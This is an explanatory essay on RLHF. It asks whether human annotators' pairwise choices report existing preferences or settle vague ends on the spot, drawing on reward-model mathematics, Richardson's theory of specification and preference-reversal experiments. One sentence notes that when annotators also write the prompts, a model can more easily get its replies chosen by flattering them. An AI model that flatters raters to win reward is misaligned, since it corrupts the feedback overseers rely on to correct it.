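# Whether human feedback on AI reports preferences or settles undecided ends

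## How human judgments become training data, and what is assumed about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers turned to it because almost anyone can pick between two answers, even though nobody could write down a formula for a good one. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have used it since.

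Most of the people who choose between AI answers are paid annotators. Developers usually call their choices preferences, which suggests that the annotator had already ranked the two answers and is only reporting the ranking. But psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and some philosophers hold that judging a concrete case can be a way of deciding what a vague aim amounts to. If they are right, some of the data that developers treat as a record of what people want instead shows what people decided on the spot, or results from how the developer asked the question.

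### From one choice to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic method in three steps. First, the developer takes a language model that has learned to continue text from the web and trains it on example conversations until it answers questions instead of continuing them. Second, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developer repeats this for tens of thousands of prompts (OpenAI used 33,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard) and uses the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes any prompt and response and returns a single number predicting how people would choose. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring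 responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

In this method, the annotators finish their work before the last step starts. The reward model then scores, in their place, responses that none of them saw, so anything odd in their choices can affect much more than the pairs they judged.

Each choice also carries little information. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale running from one response to the other. The scale had no midpoint, so annotators could not declare a tie. Training then discarded the strength of each preference and kept only which response won. The winning response is not necessarily good, since both may be wrong.

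Most reward models turn choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts about 73%, since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. A two-point lead gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

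Training uses the formula to find scores that would make the annotators' choices likely. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model until the average penalty stops falling.

### The score behind the answer

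Lambert explains the formula by saying that each item has a latent strength, and that the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of it. Taken strictly, this puts the strength in the item. When people apply the formula to human judges, they usually interpret it psychologically as well, as saying that the judge already holds some score for each response before being asked, and that the answer measures those scores imperfectly. On this interpretation, the 27% of choices that go against A are error, which averages out over enough answers.

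The mathematics does not depend on whether annotators have settled preferences. Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators choose A. All 100 might have leaned towards A while wavering. Or 73 might have firmly favored A and 27 just as firmly favored B. Or 46 might have firmly favored A while the other 54 had no view and clicked at random, half of them landing on A. The reward model fits the same one-point gap between A and B in each case.

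So the belief that a prior score exists must come from elsewhere. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces what RLHF took from philosophy, economics and control theory, and lists the assumptions that came with it. The first is that human preferences and goals exist, and the second is that all of them can be quantified and measured. Lambert and colleagues point out that even economists disagree about both. A minority think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences, and some behavioral economists have argued that preferences do not exist.

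Lambert is blunter in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook. The usual justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, one utility function can represent them. Lambert says essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labeling, depend on context and framing, and are sometimes circular. The axiom that bears most directly on annotators is completeness, which requires that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who has not yet worked out what she wants may do neither, and unlike an indifferent person, she may well object to letting a coin toss decide.

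Engineers tend to write as though annotators' choices were known to be correct. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, the formula for training the reward model compares the model's predictions with "ground-truth preference rankings". Ground truth is the data that developers treat as correct when they train and score a model. Whether annotators' choices deserve that status depends on whether the annotators were reporting preferences they already had or settling something they had not yet decided.

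### A message about a diagnosis

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a parent has just received a grave diagnosis. Reply A explains what the disease does, how long people usually live with it, and which treatments make a difference. Reply B acknowledges the shock, says that nothing needs deciding today, and asks how the family is coping. Both replies are accurate and well written. An annotator compares them and must choose the "more helpful" one. She wants chatbots to be helpful and sees that as the point of her job. She has never decided what helpfulness requires in a case like this one, but she picks B.

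The developer learns only that B beat A, and that fact is compatible with at least four different stories.

In one case, the click reports a *settled preference*, a ranking the annotator already had, as the formula suggests. For example, another annotator, who had spent ten years on a cancer ward, might have concluded long ago that people take in very little on the first day and that the numbers can wait. She would have ranked the replies the same way a week earlier, for the same reason.

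The annotator in the example has no such ranking to report. What she has is an *end*, something a person seeks for its own sake or as the point of an activity. Hers is being helpful, and it is an *undecided end*, because she has not made it definite enough to say which reply serves it better. With the two replies in front of her, she may come to think that helping someone in the first hours means steadying them, and choose B on that ground. This is *specification*: she makes a vague end more definite by deciding what it comes to in some range of circumstances. Her choice does not match any earlier ranking, since there was none, but it isn't arbitrary either. She has a reason for it, and she could apply the same reason to the next message of this kind. (Philosophers have a worked-out account of how a judgment can do this.)

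Or she may have picked B for a reason that had little to do with her. Perhaps she had just judged fifty items about tone and still had tone in mind, and would have picked A after fifty items about medical accuracy. Perhaps B came first on the screen. Wording, order and layout each make some consideration prominent, and that consideration is the *frame* in which she judges. If changing the frame changes her answer but not what she values, the answer was an *elicitation artifact*. Lambert includes framing and the interface among the things that a reward model combines into one number, along with helpfulness, honesty, tone and length.

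The last possibility is that the rater has no view and clicks something because the form requires a choice. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. An eight-point scale with no midpoint makes such answers more likely.

Psychologists use the term *constructed preferences* for rankings that people form while being asked, based on whatever considerations they have in mind at the time. The term covers both specifications and many artifacts, which can be hard to distinguish in practice. Rating fifty items about tone might make an annotator think of consolation, and she might then, on reflection, adopt it as her view of what help means here. A reasonable test is whether she would stand by the choice after learning what prompted it and whether it would guide her next one, but a single click isn't evidence of either.

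These accounts call for different responses from a developer. If judgments report settled preferences with some noise, the developer has a reason to buy more data. If they are artifacts, the developer can shuffle the order of replies and vary the wording. If they are non-attitudes, the developer can add a "no opinion" button and discard the comparisons where annotators choose it. None of this helps much if the judgments are specifications. Asking more annotators then produces more decisions, which can conflict without anyone having made a mistake.

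### Helpful by whose lights

The question "which is more helpful?" doesn't specify whose end the reply should serve. It could be the annotator's, based on what she would want to read in the user's position or how she thinks a frightened person ought to be answered. It could also be the user's, and the user may be a nurse who came for survival figures and has plenty of people to console them. The annotator can only guess the user's end, not decide it, and she may guess wrong. On the day of a diagnosis, though, the user may not have decided either.

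Or the end could be the developer's, as its labeling instructions express it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote pages of guidance on ranking responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. An annotator who works from such a document is applying someone else's criterion, and her answer is right or wrong by that criterion as far as it reaches. Instructions run out, though. If they do not cover grave medical news, then it is the developer's end that is undecided, and an hourly worker settles it on the developer's behalf. (Whether she has the standing to do so is a separate dispute.)

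An annotator's own preference, her view of what the user wants, and her reading of the guidelines can differ within a single comparison. The annotator may know that she would want the prognosis, have no idea what this user wants, and pick B because the guidelines seem to favor warmth. Her choice is then not a report of her own settled preference, which favors the other response. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators who are told to follow a given set of preferences follow the instructions or their own values.

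Another question on his list, credited to the researcher John Schulman, is whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the replies. In Anthropic's early interface, annotators held the conversation and then chose between the replies. This makes the annotator the user, which seems to remove the guesswork, but it also makes it easier for a model to get its replies chosen by flattering the annotator. An annotator who invents a message about a sick parent as part of the job is also in a different position from someone whose parent is sick.

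### What current training still takes from human comparisons

A growing share of training needs no such judgments. A program can assign the reward when a task has a checkable result, such as a mathematical answer or code that must pass its tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, or on tasks graded against a rubric (a written list of criteria), as a standard stage of training. But no program can check whether A or B is the better reply to the message about the diagnosis. For its model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company StepFun used automatic checkers for logic and code, and a reward model it had trained on pairwise preference data for tasks without a checkable answer.

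In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of a person, often using a list of written principles. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This assumes that there is a true preference around which the human answers scatter. He also reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside them knows how they balance human and AI data.

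Developers' published documents fit that picture. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that post-training aims for behavior that matches the values in a written constitution, and it also mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data lists human-preference data alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data. Neither company gives proportions, so these documents show that human comparisons are still in use but provide very little information about how much they count.

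NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that its engineers trained a special model to pass on good chat behavior, relying mainly on RLHF and adding newly collected preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists its sources as HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons that NVIDIA released; part of a collection of choices by users of the public comparison site Arena; and some synthetic safety data. The reward models in this line of work are generative, meaning they write out the strengths and weaknesses of each response before scoring it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites evidence that such models handle unfamiliar material better than plain Bradley–Terry models. Generative reward models are still rewarded in training for agreeing with the recorded choices.

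Rubrics can also be based indirectly on human choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write grading criteria for research reports, and rewarded it when its criteria ranked the annotators' preferred report above the one they rejected.

Written criteria also leave some of the original difficulty. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu AI divides what it wants from general conversation into foundational correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, and uses replies by human experts as models of style. Reply B would presumably do well on emotional intelligence, and reply A might do better on task-specific quality if the task is to inform. The criteria don't establish which quality should take priority when someone has just had bad news about a parent, so anyone comparing the two replies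 has to decide or guess.

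## How judging a case can settle an end

Philosophers disagree about whether the annotator is reasoning when she compares the two replies about the diagnosis and decides what helping would involve. Many have long held that reason only finds means to ends a person already has. If so, she either had a definite end all along or has no reason for her choice. Others, many of them starting from Aristotle, argue that much practical thinking is working out what an end involves.

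### Means to an end and parts of an end

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade; they assume the end and consider how to reach it. David Hume went further in 1739, writing that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, modern philosophers have widely regarded taking the means to one's ends as the only unproblematic demand of practical reason. Criticizing the ends themselves seems to require objective values, and many doubt that such values are compatible with a scientific view of the world.

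On this view, the annotator's end is fixed because she wants chatbots to be helpful, and the only open question is which reply helps more. But a researcher studying that question would first have to decide what to measure. Reply A would probably do better if the researcher tested what users understood about the disease a week later, and reply B if the researcher asked how alone they had felt that evening. The researcher could not settle which of these effects counts as help by collecting more data about them.

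Kolnai (1962) defends the opposite thesis in *Deliberation is of Ends*. *Practical Deliberation is Normative* credits him with the point that deliberation involves judging between competing ends. A doctor may never ask whether to heal in general, but she deliberates when healing a patient would mean overriding the patient's wishes. The annotator is in a similar position if she wants people to know the truth about their situation but also wants to spare them pain.

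Kolnai's thesis contradicts the usual translation of Aristotle's sentence. But the Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", and Wiggins (1980) argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that it covers two relations. Something can be toward an end because it causes the end, as a cloak keeps a cold person covered or a drug relieves pain. In these cases, the end is specific and settled before anyone looks for the means. Something can also be toward an end because its existence counts in itself as realizing the end, wholly or partly. Wiggins calls this a constituent of the end.

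Reply B could be a means or part of the end. Someone might defend it as a means by arguing that calmer people take in medical information better, so consoling the user today will leave them better informed next week. That prediction could turn out false. Someone else might say that calming a frightened person is part of what helping them is, whatever happens next week. This second person is saying what counts as help rather than making a prediction.

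Claims about what an end consists of can still be wrong. The philosopher Candace Vogler holds that a reason for doing something is almost always that it is a step towards completing a larger action, or a part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives an example that fails this test, in which a cook keeps chopping nuts after finishing the salad. A fifth sentence of sympathy also fails it if the recipient has asked twice for the hospital's number.

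Wiggins's examples of vague wants include a good life and an interesting holiday. A person who wants an interesting holiday can't start by looking for the most efficient way to get one, because she doesn't yet know whether it would be a week of museums or a week of walking. Before she looks up trains, she has to find a description of the holiday that she would accept as what she wanted and could carry out.

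Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, uses the example of Aramis, a transport system that was supposed to take each passenger from any station to any other with no stops and no changes. French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on it in the 1970s and 1980s. A commuter stuck in traffic might well say "build it", but Millgram says the right answer is "build what?" Nobody could ask a supplier to bid on a part until the designers had finished deciding what they wanted.

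Scholars dispute whether Aristotle himself thought this way. Wiggins reads him as treating the specification of the end as an intellectual problem for practical wisdom. *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics* (2006) argues that for Aristotle people grasp ends by wishing, a kind of rational intuition that resembles seeing more than arguing. This second view matters here whether or not it was Aristotle's, because if people see what help is when a case is in front of them, the annotator is discovering what help is and has nothing to decide.

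### Richardson's definition

Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, developed the idea most fully in a 1990 article, "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems," and a 1994 book, *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. The book's fourth chapter, *Specifying ends*, presents specification as a relation between two ends or two norms. Richardson offers it as an alternative to means–end reasoning and to deduction, in which a person applies a universal rule to a case to derive the answer.

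Deduction needs a rule without exceptions, and Richardson thinks the ends people start from aren't like that. They hold "generally speaking". Someone who wants to be helpful has not thereby committed herself to helping in every possible case, including the case of a burglar who wants help with a lock. To state his definition, Richardson uses the notion of an *absolute counterpart*, which is the same norm with the "generally speaking" removed. In the 1990 article, a norm P specifies a norm Q if and only if it meets four conditions:

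1. P and Q are of the same normative type. An end specifies an end, for example, and a prohibition specifies a prohibition.
2. Anything that would satisfy the absolute counterpart of P would also satisfy the absolute counterpart of Q.
3. P adds substance to Q, through clauses that state what, when, where, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Merely replacing "all" with "some" does not count.
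4. None of the added clauses is irrelevant to Q.

Let Q be the annotator's end of being helpful to people who write to a chatbot. Let P be the end of helping people who have just had grave news by steadying them first and giving the figures only when they ask. Whatever satisfies P also satisfies Q, because anyone who helps a person in this way has helped that person. P adds whom to help, when and how, and these details matter to helping because shock affects what a person can use.

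Other candidates fail at least one of the conditions. "Keep the user in the conversation as long as possible" fails the second, since a chatbot can do that without helping anyone. "Help some people sometimes" fails the third, and "Help people by steadying them first if their message has an even number of words" fails the fourth.

But "help people who have just had grave news by telling them plainly what to expect" meets all four conditions as well as P does, and it favors reply A. So the definition separates specifications of helpfulness from everything else, but Richardson needs something else to pick out the right one.

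### What keeps a specification from being arbitrary

In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson asked how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. He answered that she should choose the specification that gives the best fit among all her ends. He drew the idea from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, in which trained perception helps a person notice which of her ends a situation involves.

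The annotator should also consider her ends besides helpfulness. She may believe that nobody should keep medical facts from an adult who wants them. A rule of steadying people first conflicts with that belief if it lets the chatbot dodge questions, but not if the chatbot gives the figures as soon as the user asks, which is why P includes that clause. Or she may care about treating strangers as capable people and find, when she rereads reply B, that "nothing needs deciding today" sounds condescending, so fit with that end might lead her to A. Two annotators who both care about being helpful can reach opposite specifications without either reasoning badly, because their other ends differ.

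Richardson developed this method partly as an alternative to weighing principles by intuition. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* summarizes the example from his 1990 article. The parents of a severely malformed newborn sincerely wish to let the child die by having nutrition and hydration withheld. Three norms bear on the case: it is generally wrong to kill innocent persons, one should respect parents' reasonable choices about their children, and professionals should act in the best interest of those in their care. Someone who balances these norms relies on her sense of their weights to decide which prevails. Richardson objected to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of this procedure (quoted in Furlan, *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, 2024). Specifying a norm requires saying how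 far it reaches, for example that parents' choices deserve respect so long as they respect the child's own rights. Other people can examine that clause and apply it to similar cases.

As Garver explains in his review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Richardson argues that being general and being authoritative are different properties, and that some of people's firmest judgments are about particular cases. Richardson was replying to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought rational choice needed a common measure of all goods and looked for a few highly general axioms from which to derive everything else. If general principles always overrode judgments about cases, fit would be a weak guide, because the principles are the vague part. But the annotator may be surer that reply A would be cruel on this particular evening than she is of any principle about helpfulness. If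 so, she has reason to adjust her idea of help to her judgment about the reply, which means that judging a case can change an end as well as apply it.

Deliberation can even lead someone to drop the end. In one of Garver's examples, a person sets out to become a doctor, learns more about becoming and being one, and finds that law school looks better. In another, a person begins by wanting national security and, through reflection, comes to value courageous deeds for their own sake. Such deliberation has no fixed stopping point. For Richardson, the person deliberating closes the question, not an ultimate principle, and she can reopen it later. That question is about her own ends, while Richardson's later work concerns morality more broadly. The Berkley Center's *Henry Richardson's Presentation to the Moral Innovation Seminar* describes him asking how people might reduce moral indeterminacy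 in a legitimate and authoritative way.

Garver's main criticism is that Richardson treats the obstacles to reasoning about ends as inventions of philosophers. Garver points out that practical circumstances also keep people from deliberating about ends. Being paid to work through a queue of comparisons could easily be one of them.

### Specifying, picking and finding out

Some selections involve no specification because nothing is at stake between the options. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described a shopper who wants one can of soup from a shelf of identical cans, has no reason to prefer any of them, and takes one. They called this *picking* and reserved *choosing* for selecting an option because one prefers it. A picker knows that she is indifferent, so she is neither confused nor undecided.

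An annotator who is indifferent between two replies that differ only by a synonym will pick one arbitrarily. An annotator torn between replies A and B, one of which informs while the other consoles, may feel much the same, since she can't say which is better either. A small improvement to one reply can show that the two cases differ. If someone corrects a typing error in one of the near-identical replies, the indifferent annotator has a slight reason to prefer that reply and chooses it. The torn annotator would agree that the same correction makes A better than it was, but she still couldn't decide between A and B, which shows that she wasn't indifferent. Philosophers use this small-improvement argument against the completeness axiom.

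A person may also have to pick at a later stage, when two specifications fit her other ends equally well, much as a country has to pick a side of the road to drive on. Her end still becomes more definite. Unlike picking a can of soup, picking a specification affects later cases if she adopts it.

Finding out what one wanted all along is different again. Suppose the annotator had a parent who was ill, and for years afterwards she recommended the one doctor who sat down and talked before opening the file, though she never put this preference into words. When reply B strikes her as right, she recognizes a preference that had long guided her. She can be right or wrong about that preference, and her earlier behavior is evidence of it, whereas someone who specifies has no such fact about the past to get right. The two can feel the same, though. "Yes, that's what I meant by helpful" is a natural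 thing to say in either case, so an annotator's sense of recognition isn't good evidence that the preference was already there.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains why a sincere answer to a question about oneself need not be a report. A person asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky, not into her own mind, and answers by deciding whether it will rain. Moran extends the point to attitudes such as intentions and many desires. A person can answer "what do I want?" by considering what is worth wanting and making up her mind. For belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the committed stance of the believer and contrasts it with detached contemplation of one's beliefs.

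An annotator who has to mark on a labeling form which reply she prefers can answer in two ways. She can observe herself and report that she seems to be leaning towards B, or she can think about the replies and the person who wrote in, and conclude that B is better. If she does the second, "I prefer B" is true and sincere, though it was not true a minute earlier, and she has not been careless.

Moran's point doesn't apply to states like thirst, which people don't make up their minds to have. An annotator's irritation at exclamation marks may be closer to thirst than to a judgment. The point also covers only the annotator's own attitudes, not her guesses about what the user would prefer.

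### A hidden desire

A follower of Hume will suspect that, before she saw the replies, the annotator already wanted to console people more than to inform them, and that this desire moved her to click B. On this view, her thinking could not have moved her to do anything without some such desire, and what she describes as deciding was the first time she saw clearly what she already wanted.

Richardson and the Humean agree on part of this. Bernard Williams's internalism, the best-known modern version of the idea, holds that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her existing motivations. Richardson accepts a generalized internalism about reasons for action. Williams, for his part, accepted that someone who wants entertainment can reason legitimately from that motive by working out what would make for an entertaining evening. The annotator does have a prior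 desire to be helpful, which explains why she cares about getting the comparison right, but it doesn't determine how she ranks the replies. The Humean needs a second, more specific desire to explain the ranking, and the question is what evidence there is that the annotator has one.

If the only evidence is that she chose B, the claim is empty, because had she chosen A, we could have inferred a hidden desire to inform by the same reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that theories inferring preferences from behavior alone can interpret virtually anything a person does as maximizing something.

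The Humean can strengthen the objection by saying that, even before the comparison, the annotator *would* have chosen B if she had been asked and had thought about it, and that this disposition is all anyone means by a preference. One reply is that a tendency to decide in a certain way is not yet a decision, just as a judge who will predictably convict has not yet convicted. The more useful reply is to ask how stable the disposition is. If she would have chosen B with the options in any order, under any reasonable wording and after any run of earlier items, calling B her prior preference does little harm. But if she would have chosen A after a morning spent checking medical accuracy, her disposition varied with how and when she was asked, and there was no single ranking for the reward model to recover. Finding out which case is typical of annotators requires experiments rather than philosophy.

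Humeans can also use the idea of fit. Many allow that a person can criticize one desire in light of her others. But they often assume that the desires have fixed strengths, so that reasoning consists of adding them up. Richardson thinks deliberation can change what the ends are, and on his view there may be no fixed strengths to add.

### How much fit can decide

Millgram agrees that thin goals need specifying, as Aramis did, but he doubts the standard for telling a good specification from a bad one.

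Fit is closely related to *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram (2014) argues that appeals to this method will not accomplish what most philosophers suppose. One difficulty is that people rarely say what counts as agreement. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt gave an exact definition in 1998. It starts with a set of elements, such as ends and judgments, in which some pairs support each other and others conflict. Each element is either accepted or rejected, under the constraints that supporting pairs should fall on the same side and conflicting pairs on opposite sides. The most coherent division satisfies the most constraints, with important constraints counting for more.

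A set of *n* elements has 2^*n* possible divisions, about a thousand for 10 elements, a million for 20 and 10^15 for 50. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem of finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly as the set grows. Millgram discussed this kind of difficulty in "Coherence: The Price of the Ticket" (2000). If the standard is best fit among *all* of one's ends, neither an annotator with two minutes nor a philosopher with two years can know that she has met it.

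Richardson's defenders can lower the standard so that the annotator only needs to compare a few candidate specifications and notice where one clashes with something she cares about. People can do that, and they can correct the result when they notice a new clash. But her specification is then better only than the alternatives she happened to consider, and those may depend on the layout of the page.

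A second difficulty remains after this retreat, which is that ends can fit together and still be bad. Reply A fits well with the ends of someone who mainly wants to seem knowledgeable. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argued that people also learn from experience what is worth pursuing, with pleasure working as a kind of observation. Someone who plans a week's holiday around museums finds out within a few days whether that was a good idea. Richardson's account can include such experience, since it changes the judgments that a person has to fit together. But annotators mostly don't get this experience. The annotator who chooses B never learns how the user took it. Her specification can be reasonable given what she already cares about and still lack the test that corrects most people's ideas of how to help.

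### Relabeling a choice afterwards

Suppose the annotator clicked B because it was on the left. When asked why, she says people in shock need steadying first. Her answer meets Richardson's four conditions and might fit her other ends perfectly. If that is enough to make her choice a specification, people can turn almost any choice into one after the fact, and the term explains nothing.

The four conditions can't meet this worry, because they describe only a relation between two norms and not what anyone was thinking. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, examines the related problem of how stable the connection remains between an ethical theory's foundations and what people later derive from them by specifying. Furlan raises a third problem, the thesis that nobody can give a finite list of all the exceptions to a moral principle. If that is right, a person can escape any specification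 by adding one more exception, and the annotator who prefers A for the next frightened user can always find some difference between the cases.

Adopting a specification commits a person to applying it in later cases. If she now holds that people in shock need steadying first, she should judge the next such message the same way or name a difference that bears on helping. It would count that the user is a nurse who asked for the survival rate, but not that the reply appeared on the right. She should also accept the specification's consequences, including that some users will wait longer for facts they wanted. A reason she made up to satisfy a questioner will tend to fail these demands, although it may take several cases to show this. She might also come to believe the reason she made up and live by it from then on. In that case, her click was arbitrary or an effect of layout, and she adopted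 the specification afterward.

A related objection is that specifying an end seems to let people create reasons from nothing, which philosophers call *bootstrapping* and mostly regard as implausible. For example, an annotator who decides that help means consolation seems to give herself a reason to console. But that reason comes from the wider end of being helpful. If being helpful is worth doing, then so is the form of it she has settled on, provided that it really is a form of helping. If being helpful were worthless, specifying what it means would not give her a reason to console.

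### When a quick comparison would count

A quick judgment may still specify an end. On Richardson's reading of Aristotle, specification relies heavily on trained perception, which can be fast. The criteria below are drawn from Wiggins, Richardson and Moran, but none of them proposed the list, and it is not an established test.

1. An end is in play. The annotator is trying to be helpful, or to serve some other end she holds, and is not merely clearing her queue.
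2. The judgment narrows that end. She comes away with a view about people who have just had grave news, or something similar, on grounds that bear on helping them. Liking the look of reply B is not enough.
3. The narrower end fits her other ends, at least the ones she can see are relevant, such as honesty.
4. She stands by it on reflection, including reflection on what prompted it.
5. It guides later cases. She judges similar messages similarly, or can point to a relevant difference. (How long such judgments last is a question for experiments that measure them again.)

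The criteria come in degrees, and a judgment can meet some of them and fail others. For example, an annotator who narrows her idea of help quite definitely in the morning but forgets it by lunch has specified her end, but only for a few hours.

A developer could test whether a judgment meets the criteria by asking the annotator for her reason and then showing her a second message. In it, someone whose parent has the same diagnosis writes that they have read about the disease and want to know how long their parent has left. If she switches to the informative reply and explains that this person asked, she is applying the end she settled on. If she picks the consoling reply again because it is warmer, she has either a different end from the one she gave or no very definite end.

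## Psychological experiments that change the question and keep the options the same

If the annotator preferred reply B before anyone asked her, she should prefer it however the developer asks. She should choose B over A, give B a higher score out of ten when she rates the replies one by one, and ask a higher price for B if she were selling them. Around 1970, psychologists began testing this consistency by offering people the same options twice and changing only the question. Much of the early work used gambles, because a gamble's average payoff is easy to calculate.

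### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic of the Oregon Research Institute had found that people choosing between gambles go mainly by the chances, while people pricing a gamble go mainly by the money. If so, the right pair of bets should lead the same person to choose one and ask a higher price for the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tried pairs like this one:

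- The P bet (P for probability) offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is its average payoff over many plays. It is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the P bet and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the $ bet, so the two bets pay almost the same on average.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Across six pairs they chose the P bet 51% of the time, but after 83% of those choices they put a higher price on the $ bet. When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time.

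The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong", and the preferences they later contradicted were as strong as the rest. An annotator's confidence in her choice is therefore weak evidence that she would give the same answer to a different question.

These students were playing for imaginary money. To see whether real gamblers would do the same, the two psychologists set up a computer and a roulette wheel on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running the game. In one pair, the P bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The $ bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips. Slovic reports in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, that players chose the two bets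 about equally often but priced the $ bet higher 88% of the time. Of those who chose the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. So for this pair, a little over 40% of all players chose one bet and priced the other higher.

The original report, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), covers 44 people who finished the game, including seven casino dealers. When players chose the P bet from a favorable pair, they priced the $ bet higher 81% of the time. The reversal ran the other way for unfavorable bets, which were made by swapping the wins and losses and which players would pay to avoid. When players chose the $ bet as the less bad of the two, they then offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the P bet 76% of the time. (This leaves out about a third of the unfavorable pairs, mostly ones where a player priced one bet as good and the other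 as bad.) The unfavorable bets rule out the explanation that people ask high prices for $ bets as a bargaining habit or because they like to play, since either motive would have made players less willing to pay to escape a $ bet.

### Why random slips do not explain it

On the usual interpretation of the reward model's formula, people have a true ranking and sometimes misreport it. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether misreporting could produce their results. Suppose a share p of answers come from a true preference for the P bet and the rest from a true preference for the $ bet, and suppose people slip at some fixed rate when choosing and at some other fixed rate when pricing. Let *a* be the proportion of cases in which people choose the P bet and price it higher, *b* the proportion in which they choose P and price $ higher, *c* the proportion in which they choose $ and price P higher,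 and *d* the proportion in which they favor $ both times. The slip rates cancel out, which leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment the four proportions were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no mixture of true preferences and random slips of this kind fits the results. Even when p is one half, the two kinds of inconsistency should be equally common, and one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

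A developer could not remove this disagreement by collecting more data. A thousand more choices and a thousand more prices would make both estimates more exact, but people would still tend to choose one bet and ask a higher price for the other.

### Procedure invariance

The reversals violate a principle that Slovic and others call *procedure invariance*: equivalent methods of finding out which of two options a person prefers should give the same result. Weighing obeys this principle, since two stones rank the same whether they are compared on a balance or weighed one at a time on a scale. For bets, the principle requires that a person prefer a bet to a sum of cash exactly when her price for the bet is higher than that sum.

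A reversal might also occur because the person's preferences are circular and both methods measure them correctly. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $7. The experimenter then asks her to choose between $5 and each bet. If her prices are accurate, she will take the $ bet over $5, and $5 over the P bet. Since she also chose the P bet over the $ bet, her preferences are circular. If she takes $5 over the $ bet, that choice contradicts her price of $7.

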